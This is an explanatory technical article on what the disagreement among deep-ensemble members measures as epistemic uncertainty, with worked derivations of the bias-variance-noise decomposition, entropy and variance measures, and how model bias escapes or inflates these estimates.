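# Ensemble variance as epistemic uncertainty: what the spread of a deep ensemble measures and misses

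## Bias, variance, noise and the two kinds of uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks with the same architecture and training set that differ only in their random seeds, which set each network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The user runs every network, or member, on the same input and averages the outputs. The members rarely agree exactly, and many researchers use the size of their disagreement, called the ensemble spread, to estimate how much the networks could still learn about that input from more data. On this reading, close agreement suggests that the training data already determine the answer.

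People want a measure of epistemic uncertainty because a single network can be both confident and wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of an image classifier that labelled one test photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88% certainty, both incorrectly. Whether the spread among several networks can reveal such errors depends on the sources of the errors, which statisticians usually divide into bias, variance and noise.

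### Noise, squared bias and variance

Consider regression, the task of predicting a number. At an input x the label is

y = f(x) + ε

where f is a fixed function that nobody knows and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², which may differ from one input to another. So f(x) is the average label at x, and Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, show that no other predictor has a lower expected squared error. A training procedure takes a set D of labelled examples and a random seed s and returns a network. Write g(x; D, s) for that network's prediction at x, or g for short. Chance enters the prediction twice, since another sample of examples would have produced a different network, and so would another seed on the same examples. Geman and colleagues averaged over training sets only. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern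 Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, added the randomness of training itself, and the derivation here follows their set-up. Let ḡ be the average of g at x over all training sets of the same size and all seeds.

How large is the squared error on a fresh label, averaged over the noise, the training sets and the seeds? Begin by putting f between the label and the prediction:

y − g = (y − f) + (f − g)

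Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(y − f)(f − g). Here y − f is just the noise in the fresh label. It has mean zero and no connection with the training data or the seed, so the cross term averages to zero, while the square of y − f averages to σ². Next put ḡ between f and the prediction:

f − g = (f − ḡ) + (ḡ − g)

At a given x, f − ḡ is a fixed number, and ḡ − g averages to zero by the definition of ḡ, so this cross term vanishes as well. What remains is

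E[(y − g)²] = σ² + (f − ḡ)² + E[(g − ḡ)²]

Expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction, and variance is the scatter of individual predictions around that average.

As an invented example, suppose f(x) = 10 and the label is 8 or 12 with equal probability, so σ² = 4. Suppose also that there are only two possible training sets, A and B, and two seeds, all equally likely. The networks trained on A predict 11 and 13, and those trained on B predict 13 and 15. The average prediction is 13, so the bias is 3 and the squared bias is 9. The four predictions differ from their average by 2, 0, 0 and 2, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. The expected squared error is therefore 4 + 9 + 2 = 15, which matches the average squared error over all eight pairings of a prediction with a label.

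The split is this clean only for squared error. Neal and colleagues note that common classification losses, such as cross-entropy, do not divide so neatly. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) uses a generalised version that holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Outside a simulation nobody knows f, so nobody can compute the bias directly. Neal and colleagues measured it on image datasets by using the observed labels in place of f, which amounts to assuming that the labels contain no noise. Ensembles are appealing partly because their spread can be computed without f or any labels at the input in question.

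### Networks that fit the noise

Modern networks are often overparameterized, meaning they have far more weights than training examples. Such a network can interpolate, or fit every training label exactly, noise included. Geman and colleagues worked out the consequence for a simple interpolating fit. At a training input, the prediction equals the training label, which is f(x) plus noise. Over repeated draws of the labels, the prediction averages to f(x), so its bias there is zero, and its variance is σ², the variance of the noise. The expected squared error on a fresh label at the same input is therefore 2σ², with σ² from the noise in each label. But ensemble members that interpolate the same training set all predict the same label at that input, so their spread is zero even though the variance is σ².

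Geman and colleagues expected large networks to have low bias but high variance. Neal and colleagues found that in networks with a single hidden layer, bias and variance both fell as the layer grew wider, even with only 100 training examples from a dataset of handwritten digits. A very large network can therefore fit its training data exactly without having high variance.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

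*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces the second vocabulary to the history of probability, where the philosopher Ian Hacking and others distinguished aleatoric probability, the stable frequency of an event, from epistemic probability, a degree of belief. Risk analysts later applied the words to uncertainty in models, including Stephen Hora in 1996 and Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen in 2009. Machine learning researchers adopted them from about 2014.

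Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and can be reduced with more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two examples. Someone about to flip a coin does not know whether it will land heads or tails, and further study will not help. Someone asked whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but can look it up in a dictionary. Both people would put the odds at fifty-fifty, so a single probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present. Researchers therefore look for a second number to go with the prediction.

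For supervised learning, Gruber and colleagues give the definition that fits the decomposition best: aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the label given the input, and epistemic uncertainty is everything else. Many authors divide the epistemic part again. Model uncertainty concerns whether the chosen class of models contains the truth at all, and estimation uncertainty concerns whether training on limited data has found the best model in the class. (Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the latter approximation uncertainty.)

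In deep learning, the meaning of "epistemic" has tended to narrow to the estimation part. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, the word in this field usually refers to uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which a larger training set would reduce. One argument for the narrower use, from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, is that a large neural network can express almost any function, so model uncertainty essentially disappears and only the uncertainty from limited data is left. Gruber and colleagues reject this because it assumes that the inputs include every relevant feature, measured without error, which is untrue in many applications. The disagreement matters for ensembles because accepting the narrow definition already implies that scatter among fitted networks is the right thing to measure.

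The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the problem. A die roll is the textbook case of pure chance, but a forecaster who could measure the die's starting position and every rotation could predict the number, leaving no aleatoric uncertainty. Similarly, two classes that overlap when the data have one feature may separate completely once somebody records another, in which case the uncertainty that looked irreducible came from missing data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so the extra feature raises epistemic uncertainty as it lowers aleatoric uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go as far as to call the split of predictive entropy into the two kinds a modelling convention. The distinction seems sharp only when the inputs, the labels and the source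 of the data are fixed, as the definitions here assume.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is useful because the two call for different remedies. Jain and Bates (2025) write in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that more training data of the same sort will probably improve the model where epistemic uncertainty is high, but that only richer data will help where aleatoric uncertainty is high. The clearest use is active learning, in which a system chooses which examples people should label next. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling the examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than labelling at random, while adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

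### The deep ensemble recipe

Researchers averaged neural networks to improve accuracy long before they paid much attention to how the networks disagreed. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017) turned the practice into a method for estimating uncertainty. The main alternative at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which starts from a probability distribution over the weights and updates it on the training data. Exact updating is intractable for all but very small networks, and the approximations were slower than ordinary training and harder to implement. Lakshminarayanan and his colleagues wanted a method that needed only small changes to an existing training script.

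In the deep ensemble recipe, each network outputs a probability distribution over the label, which in regression is given by a predicted mean and variance. The training loss is a proper scoring rule, so a network does best when its predicted variance matches the real scatter of the labels. An optional step smooths the predictions around the data by adding a copy of each training input, shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. The user trains several networks independently, five by default, and combines them with equal weights. The next section gives the formulas for estimating each kind of uncertainty from the members' outputs.

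Ensemble members can also be trained on different data. In bagging, each model trains on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, which contains on average only 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, and that random starting weights and shuffled data gave enough variety for good performance, so they trained every member on the full training set. The spread of a deep ensemble therefore doesn't measure how its predictions would have changed with another sample of data, unless differences between seeds happen to mimic that variation.

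Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted deep ensembles to give a good estimate of total predictive uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic together. On a toy problem with 20 training points from the curve y = x³ plus noise, they tested an existing heuristic, which trains ordinary networks on squared error and uses the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty. This did worse than training a single network to learn its own variance. Combining several such networks improved the results further, especially away from the training points. Nine years later, Gillis and Trappenberg still describe deep ensembles as the gold standard among the methods they survey.

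### Which terms can the spread contain?

In the bias-variance-noise decomposition, noise is aleatoric uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues match variance with estimation uncertainty and bias with model uncertainty, which makes both epistemic. The usual reading of an ensemble also takes noise as aleatoric and variance as epistemic, but it leaves out bias and treats the spread among the members as the estimate of the variance.

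The variance in the formula is an average over every seed and every training set that might have been drawn, but the spread comes from perhaps five seeds and one training set. In the invented example, two networks trained on set A predict 11 and 13. Their average is 12 and their spread, measured as a variance, is 1. The full variance was 2 and the squared bias was 9, but neither number can be worked out from the two predictions. Averaging the two members also removes the effect of the seed from the ensemble's prediction, so the variance due to the seed, which is all the spread measures, no longer contributes to the ensemble's error.

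The proportions in this example are arbitrary, and an ensemble of real networks may capture a larger share of the epistemic uncertainty, though this is disputed. Jain and Bates agree that a deep ensemble captures only the randomness of training, but in their classification experiments this randomness accounts for most of the epistemic uncertainty they can estimate, which they think explains why ensembles work so well. Jiménez and colleagues reply that such estimates entirely omit the bias and the uncertainty due to the choice of training data, and advise users to treat them as lower bounds on epistemic uncertainty.

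## How a deep ensemble computes its two uncertainty estimates

A deep ensemble estimates aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the uncertainties in its members' predictions, and it uses the ensemble spread as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In both regression and classification, the two estimates add up to the uncertainty of the averaged prediction.

### Regression

In regression, a member's predicted mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) at an input x define a Gaussian distribution for the label. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood. For one training example (x, y) this equals, apart from a constant,

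½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

Increasing the predicted variance shrinks the second term, which contains the error, but raises the first. If the predicted mean is 2 and the label is 3, the loss is 1.31 at a predicted variance of 0.25, 0.50 at 1, and 0.82 at 4. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, which is 1 in this example.

Few datasets contain many labels for the same input, but networks give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the predicted variance tends to settle near the average squared error over neighbouring examples. This average matches the label noise only if the predicted mean is accurate, since any bias in the mean inflates the learned variance. A member that interpolates its training data instead underestimates the noise. Its training errors are zero, so the loss keeps falling as the predicted variance shrinks towards zero, however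 noisy the labels are. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training might overfit.

To draw a label from the whole ensemble, pick one of the M members at random and draw from its Gaussian. If the pick is member m, the squared distance between the label and the ensemble mean μ̄ is σₘ² + (μₘ − μ̄)² on average. Averaging over the members gives the law of total variance:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

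The average member variance is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the member means is the epistemic estimate.

For example, five members might predict means of 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.0 and variances of 0.25, 0.36, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.34. The variances average 0.30, which is the aleatoric estimate. The means average 2.1 and differ from that average by −0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. The squares of these differences average 0.032, which is the epistemic estimate. The total variance is 0.332, about 90% of it aleatoric, so a user would conclude that more data of the same kind would help little.

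Dividing the sum of squares by M − 1 = 4 instead of 5 raises the epistemic estimate from 0.032 to 0.04. This corrects for the five means lying closer to their own average than to the average over networks from all possible seeds. The uncorrected value is the variance among the five members, so 0.04 is the better estimate of the seed variance, which is the variance over all possible seeds with the training set fixed.

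Some ensembles have no variance output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) evaluates such an ensemble of networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, and warns against treating its spread as the total predictive uncertainty.

The variance split also uses only the members' means and variances. If two members predict the same mean but one gives a variance of 0.1 and the other 10, the epistemic estimate is zero, although their noise estimates differ. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure for members whose distributions peak in different places, and adds a measure based on mutual information, which depends on the full shape of each distribution. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the variance and mutual information measures roughly match when each member's distribution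 is close to Gaussian and the variances are about equal.

### Classification

For a problem with K classes, member m outputs a list of probabilities pₘ, and the ensemble's prediction p̄ is the average of these lists. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is log 2, about 0.69 nats. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits in two:

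H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + mutual information

The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy of the members' predictions. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that choosing a single network amounts to treating its probabilities as exactly right, which leaves only the randomness of the label as a source of uncertainty. Nobody knows which network to choose, so the user averages the entropies of all of them.

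The remainder is the mutual information, which serves as the epistemic estimate. It measures how much the uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if we knew which member had generated it. It also equals the average of D(pₘ‖p̄) over the members, where D(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. This average is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the members, and it is zero only if they all predict the same probabilities.

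Variance can also measure epistemic uncertainty in classification. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, takes the variance of each class probability across the members and sums over the classes. For K classes, the sum lies between 0 and (K − 1)/K. It equals the members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's Brier score. The Brier score is the sum over classes of the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The two quantities are equal because, for any set of numbers, the average squared distance to a target exceeds the squared distance from their mean to that target by their variance. The ensemble's improvement is therefore the same whichever class is correct, and it can be computed without the label.

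Suppose two ten-member ensembles each answer a yes-or-no question. In one, every member gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. In the other, five members give it 0.99 and five give it 0.01. Both ensembles predict 0.5 on average.

| | Entropy of the average (nats) | Average member entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
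| Half at 0.99, half at 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

If every member of the ensemble gives a binary outcome a probability of 0.5, all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, because the predictions don't differ. If half the members predict a probability near 0 and the other half near 1, nearly all the uncertainty counts as epistemic, because each member assigns almost all its probability to one outcome and half of them must be wrong.

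The two measures of spread can rank inputs differently when some classes are unlikely. For small disagreements, mutual information is approximately

½ Σ (variance of pₖ) / p̄ₖ

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses this approximation to divide mutual information into a contribution from each class. With two classes, if two members give one class probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, the mutual information is 0.00005 nats. If they give it 0.005 and 0.015, the variance is the same but the mutual information is 0.0013 nats, about 25 times as much. This greater sensitivity at low probabilities may be useful when the rare class is a dangerous disease.

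### Estimating the spread from five members

Five members give a poor estimate of a variance. If the member means follow a Gaussian distribution over seeds, the standard error of the estimated variance is √(2/(M − 1)) times the true value, which is 71% for five members and 47% for ten. In the regression example, where the corrected estimate was 0.04, a 95% confidence interval for the seed variance runs from 0.014 to 0.33. The seed variance could plausibly be anywhere from a twentieth of the aleatoric estimate of 0.30 to slightly more than that estimate. Reducing the standard error to 10% would take about 200 members.

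Mutual information estimated from a finite ensemble is also noisy, and it is too low on average. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected shortfall equals the average KL divergence between the mean prediction of the sampled members and the mean prediction of infinitely many members. The average member entropy does not have this bias.

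Suppose half of all seeds lead to a network that predicts 0.99 and half to one that predicts 0.01, so the true mutual information is 0.64 nats. Five networks split three to two with probability 10/16, which gives an estimate of 0.62, and four to one with probability 5/16, which gives 0.45. With probability 1/16, all five make the same prediction and the estimate is zero. The average estimate over many such ensembles is 0.53.

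Real networks show the same shortfall. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the full ensemble with every subset of five. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mutual information averaged over the test images was 0.071 with ten members and 0.059 with five, while the average member entropy was 0.048 in both cases. They consider the results fairly robust to ensemble size. But these figures are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show how noisy the estimates are for a single image.

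The M − 1 correction does not carry over to mutual information. Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife instead, an older statistical method that recomputes the entropy of the average with each member left out in turn. If p̄₋ᵢ is the average without member i, the corrected total entropy is

M · H(p̄) − ((M − 1)/M) Σ H(p̄₋ᵢ)

and subtracting the average member entropy gives the corrected mutual information. In the example with two kinds of network, the jackknife moves the average estimate from 0.53 to 0.66, close to the true 0.64. But it turns a three-to-two split into 0.74 nats, more than the maximum of 0.69 for two classes. Christensen and colleagues caution that the correction is approximate, particularly when the ensemble is small and the predictions are close to certain.

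A small ensemble also limits the values the two estimates can take. Mutual information cannot exceed log M, which is 1.61 nats for five members, although total entropy can reach 6.9 nats with a thousand classes. Mutual information is limited further when the members are confident. Suppose four of five members are certain of class A and the fifth gives class B a probability of 0.01. The average member entropy is 0.0112 nats and the mutual information is 0.0032 nats. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, no other set of five predictions with the same total entropy has higher mutual information. At that total entropy, the aleatoric estimate must therefore be more than three times the epistemic one, whatever the reason for the disagreement. Limits of this kind apply only when the average member entropy is below (log 2)/M, or 0.14 nats for five members, but confident networks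 produce many predictions in that range.

### Objections to mutual information

Even with unlimited members, mutual information may be the wrong measure of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues represent a learner's knowledge about an input as a distribution over the possible class probabilities, of which an ensemble is a small sample. In their view, a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, rise when the distribution spreads out around the same mean, and stay the same when the distribution moves without changing its shape.

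For a yes-or-no question, the standard way to represent complete ignorance is to treat every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Mutual information is then only 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit (0.69 nats), and the remaining 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. Mutual information is highest for a learner who thinks the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, with equal odds, even though this learner knows that the outcome involves no chance. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses more than ignorance.

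Mutual information also changes when a distribution shifts without changing shape. Wimmer and colleagues compare a uniform distribution between 0.3 and 0.7 with one between 0.45 and 0.85. They report 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but integrating the entropy directly gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect is small in this example. Jain and Bates defend this dependence on location, arguing that if the true outcome is nearly certain and the model's predictions still vary, more data should remove most of that uncertainty, so the epistemic estimate should be high.

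Mutual information rises when a distribution of predicted probabilities spreads out around the same mean. Entropy is concave, so the spread lowers the average member entropy and leaves the entropy of the mean unchanged. Wimmer and colleagues state that mutual information can fall in this case, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats this, but the claim seems to be mistaken. The example in the original paper compares distributions with means of 0.7 and 0.5, so it does not test the claim.

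The requirement that a measure always rise with spread also conflicts with the requirement that it be highest for an ignorant learner, represented by the uniform distribution. Moving each probability p in that distribution to 1 with chance p, and to 0 otherwise, spreads the distribution out without changing its mean. The result represents a learner torn between 0 and 1, and any measure that always rises with spread must rank this learner above the ignorant one. No measure can satisfy both requirements in their strict form, so failing the ignorance test is weaker evidence against mutual information than it first appears.

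The objection to the aleatoric estimate is more serious in practice. Average member entropy depends on what the members have learned, and poorly trained members may be unsure for reasons other than noise. When Wimmer and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 ensemble on 1% of the images, the aleatoric estimate was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 when they used all the images. The randomness of the labels had not changed, so most of the 0.71 was epistemic. The estimate's dependence on what the members have learned may also help explain why the two estimates are often correlated in benchmarks.

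Wimmer and colleagues question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, their difference, which is the aleatoric estimate, is zero even when the labels are very noisy. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

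### Measures from proper scoring rules

One response to the dispute over axioms is to derive the measures from a loss function. Every strictly proper scoring rule comes with its own entropy, the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and its own divergence, the extra loss from reporting the wrong ones. For any such rule,

entropy of the average = average member entropy + average divergence of the members from the average

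The formulas for the two uncertainty estimates depend on the loss used to score predictions. Log loss leads to Shannon entropy and mutual information. The Brier score leads to the summed variance of the class probabilities, and squared error on a predicted mean leads to the decomposition in the law of total variance.

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) use this connection to argue that uncertainty measures need no axioms of their own. They draw labels from a member's predicted distribution and score the true distribution against them. The average score is the sum of a bias term, the spread and the member uncertainty. On this account, entropy and variance measures disagree because they come from different losses, and neither is wrong. Users can choose the measure that matches their loss, so a forecaster whose loss is the Brier score should probably use the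 variance. This does not answer the objection that member uncertainty falls with more data, because the average member entropy is the same number under either account.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which shows which classes the uncertainty concerns. *An Isotropic Approach* adopts the variance form of this method on the grounds that it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found. It does avoid the violation for changes of location, since moving a distribution leaves its variance unchanged, but it still ranks conflict above ignorance. For a yes-or-no question, the summed variance is 0.50 for the learner torn between 0 and 1 and 0.17 under the uniform distribution, which represents ignorance.

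*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) discusses another measure, the expected pairwise KL divergence, which compares the members directly by averaging D(pᵢ‖pⱼ) over all ordered pairs of different members. Because it never uses the averaged prediction, it avoids the downward bias of mutual information in small ensembles. However, it grows without bound as the members approach certainty. The ensemble divided between 0.99 and 0.01 scores 2.5 nats. The computation also grows with the square of the ensemble size, which is trivial for the 20 pairs in an ensemble of five but matters for large ensembles with many classes. The paper proposes a score that needs less computation and compares the gap between the two leading classes with the members' disagreement about them.

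All these measures are computed from whatever members training produces. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that when the training objective fully determines the predictor, expected disagreement tends to zero as training continues, for any ensemble size, while the problem's epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Under those conditions, every measure of spread also tends to zero.

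## Bias, the part of the error that ensemble spread does not report

Every measure of spread compares the members of an ensemble with one another. If they all make the same mistake at an input, the spread there is zero, however large the mistake. For squared error, this missing part of the error is the squared bias. Classifiers are usually trained with log loss, which needs a more general form of the bias-variance decomposition.

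### Bias and variance for any proper scoring rule

The general form replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence. Take a strictly convex function φ, whose graph always curves upwards, and draw the tangent to the graph at a point a. At any other point b the graph lies above the tangent, and the divergence D(b, a) is the height of the gap:

D(b, a) = φ(b) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(b − a)

With φ(a) = a², the gap is (b − a)², the squared error. For probabilities over several classes, a tangent plane replaces the tangent line, and if φ is the negative of Shannon entropy, the gap is the KL divergence. Every strictly proper scoring rule has such a φ, equal to the negative of the rule's entropy.

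Let p be the true distribution of the label at an input, and p̂ the prediction of one trained network. Jiménez and colleagues write the expected loss over all training sets and seeds as

expected loss = H(p) + D(p, p*) + E[D(p*, p̂)]

Here H(p) is the entropy of the noise, D(p, p*) is the generalised bias and E[D(p*, p̂)] is the generalised variance. The central prediction p* is the distribution with the smallest average divergence D(p*, p̂) from the networks' predictions. For squared error, it is the plain average. For log loss, as Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ensembles of Classifiers*, it comes from averaging the log probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling to sum to 1.

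Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove that a bias-variance decomposition exists for every strictly proper scoring rule. To get the variance term, they change coordinates (for log loss, from probabilities to their logarithms), then take the mean of a convex function of the transformed predictions and subtract the function's value at the mean of the transformed predictions. If the function is a², this gives the usual variance, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean.

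Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.9, and that half of all networks predict 0.6 and half predict 0.8. The central prediction is 0.71. The table compares the parts of the expected log loss with the estimates from a large ensemble with equal numbers of each kind of network.

| Part of the expected loss | True value (nats) | Ensemble's estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise entropy | 0.325 | 0.587 (average member entropy) |
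| Generalised bias | 0.107 | none |
| Generalised variance | 0.025 | 0.024 (mutual information) |

The true values add up to 0.457, the average log loss of the two predictions. Mutual information is close to the generalised variance here because the members differ only slightly. The two formulas use different centres and take the divergence in opposite directions. For the ensemble divided between 0.99 and 0.01, mutual information is 0.64 nats and the generalised variance is 1.61.

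The bias in this example is four times the variance, and the ensemble does not estimate it. The aleatoric estimate is also too high, because the members assign too low a probability to "yes". If the true probability were 0.5, the noise entropy would be 0.693 and the same estimate would be too low.

### Why reducible error includes bias

Someone who knew p exactly would face only the noise, so both bias and variance come from a lack of knowledge. *DEUP* (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction; Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) accordingly defines epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the expected loss of a predictor at an input minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve there. For squared error the excess risk is (f(x) − g(x))², and its average over training sets and seeds is the squared bias plus the variance. In the invented regression example at the start, this average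 is 9 + 2 = 11, while the spread of the two networks trained on set A is 1.

Lahlou and colleagues point out that the effective capacity of a neural network depends on its training data, so more data of the same kind can reduce its bias. By contrast, a straight line fitted to a curve stays wrong however many points the user collects, and only a better model helps.

Jiménez and colleagues divide bias into two parts. Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best predictor in the model class, and estimation bias is the gap between that best predictor and the central prediction that training produces. The argument that large networks have no model uncertainty because they can express almost any function applies only to approximation error. Estimation bias remains because training sets are finite and regularization, such as weight decay or early stopping, keeps a network from fitting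 the data too closely. Lahlou and colleagues add two other causes, a limited computing budget and gradient descent's tendency to favor some solutions over others, which may leave part of a network's capacity unused.

Regularization lowers variance whether or not it makes the predictions more accurate. For example, multiplying an unbiased estimate with variance 1 by 0.8 reduces its variance to 0.64. If the true value is 1, the squared bias is 0.04 and the expected squared error drops from 1 to 0.68. If the true value is 10, the squared bias is 4 and the expected squared error rises to 4.64. The variance is 0.64 in both cases, so it cannot show whether the shrinkage helped.

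Approximation and estimation error resemble bias and variance but are different quantities, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes. One reason is that the central prediction may lie outside the model class. Jiménez and colleagues give the example of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. The central prediction of stumps can be a more complex tree, and if that tree is closer to the truth than any stump, the estimation bias is negative.

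### How bias leaks into the noise estimate

In regression, the variance that each member learns absorbs part of the bias. Suppose that a member's predicted mean around some input is wrong by b = f(x) − μ(x), although the training data contain plenty of labels there. The gap between a label and the prediction is then

y − μ(x) = ε + b

Its square is ε² + 2bε + b². The noise averages to zero, so the average squared gap is σ² + b². If the member predicts variance v, its average loss, apart from a constant, is

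½ log v + (σ² + b²) / (2v)

The derivative of this expression with respect to v is 1/(2v) − (σ² + b²)/(2v²), which is zero at v = σ² + b². The best variance to predict is therefore the noise variance plus the squared error of the member's mean.

With a noise variance of 0.01 and a mean that is wrong by 0.5, the learned variance is 0.26. If every member has the same wrong mean, the spread is zero and the decomposition counts all the uncertainty as noise. The total is correct, because the squared error on a fresh label averages 0.26. But 96% of it comes from the wrong mean, and a user who trusted the split would conclude that more data could not help.

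If the members' means differ, the aleatoric estimate also includes the spread. For example, if the noise variance is 0.01 and two members' means are wrong by 0.4 and 0.6 in the same direction, the members learn variances of 0.17 and 0.37. These average 0.27, which is the sum of the noise (0.01), the squared error of the averaged mean (0.25) and the spread (0.01). The total variance therefore includes the spread twice and comes to 0.28, while the ensemble's true expected squared error is 0.26.

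Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) derive the leak in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*. They note that earlier studies judged these methods by prediction error and did not check the learned variance against the true noise. Jiménez and colleagues repeat the result, but the formula in their main text appears to mistakenly use the noisy label y instead of the true mean f(x). This would count the noise twice and give 0.27 in the first example. Their appendix has the correct formula.

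A large learned variance also makes the wrong mean harder to correct. The pull of one example on the predicted mean is (y − μ)/v, so raising v from 0.01 to 0.26 makes the pull 26 times weaker. This fits earlier reports cited by Zhang and colleagues that a network predicts worse when it learns its variance along with its mean, because the well-predicted examples dominate the loss. Researchers have proposed warm-up periods, reweighted losses and two-stage training. Jiménez and colleagues reply that these remedies may improve the mean, but the learned variance still includes any error that remains in the mean.

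Zhang and colleagues try to keep bias out of the noise estimate. Their method estimates the noise in each training label and constrains the estimates to average to zero across the dataset. When the noise level is uniform, this removes the part of the error that is the same everywhere. If the predicted mean is too low by 0.5 at every input, the method recovers the true noise variance of 0.01. If it is too low by 0.5 on half the inputs and too high by 0.5 on the other half, the errors already average to zero, so the constraint does not remove them and the estimate stays at 0.26.

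Overfitting has the opposite effect, even in a model that does not interpolate the training data. In ordinary linear regression with n examples and p coefficients, the average squared training error is σ²(1 − p/n) when the model is correct. If p = n/2, a learned variance that matches this error is half the true noise variance. An aleatoric estimate can therefore be too high because of bias, too low because of overfitting, or about right because the two cancel. Fitting the variance on held-out examples would correct the underestimate, but the estimate would still include b² because held-out errors contain it too.

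### An ensemble that smooths over a sine curve

Jiménez and colleagues illustrate the problem in their position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They use a synthetic curve,

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + ε

with noise variance x⁴ and inputs between 0 and 1. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4 the curve passes through more than seven full oscillations with almost no noise. Beyond 0.4 it is smooth, but the noise grows. Only about 18% of the inputs fall below 0.4 under the distribution that Jiménez and colleagues chose, so a training set of 100 examples has roughly 18 points with which to trace seven oscillations.

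Each member had four hidden layers of 100 units and predicted a mean and a variance. On the left side, the ensemble did not recover the curve. Its spread there stayed low, and its aleatoric estimate was far too high, although the labels contained hardly any noise. Larger training sets corrected the aleatoric estimate only on the right side, but they kept reducing the spread even where the ensemble was still wrong.

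With 100 training examples, the spread averaged 0.007 over the test inputs and the bias averaged 0.147. The spread is a variance and the bias is in the units of the label, so the bias has to be squared before the two can be compared. A mean of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so the average squared bias was at least 0.022, about three times the spread. With 500 examples, the average squared bias was at least 0.010 and the average spread was 0.004.

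Some of that bias probably reflects the particular training sets. When Jiménez and colleagues averaged over networks trained on 20 fresh datasets, which they call the reference distribution, the figure for 100 examples fell from 0.147 to 0.084. By this estimate, on average over the inputs, the squared bias is at least as large as the spread, and the gap is widest on the left side.

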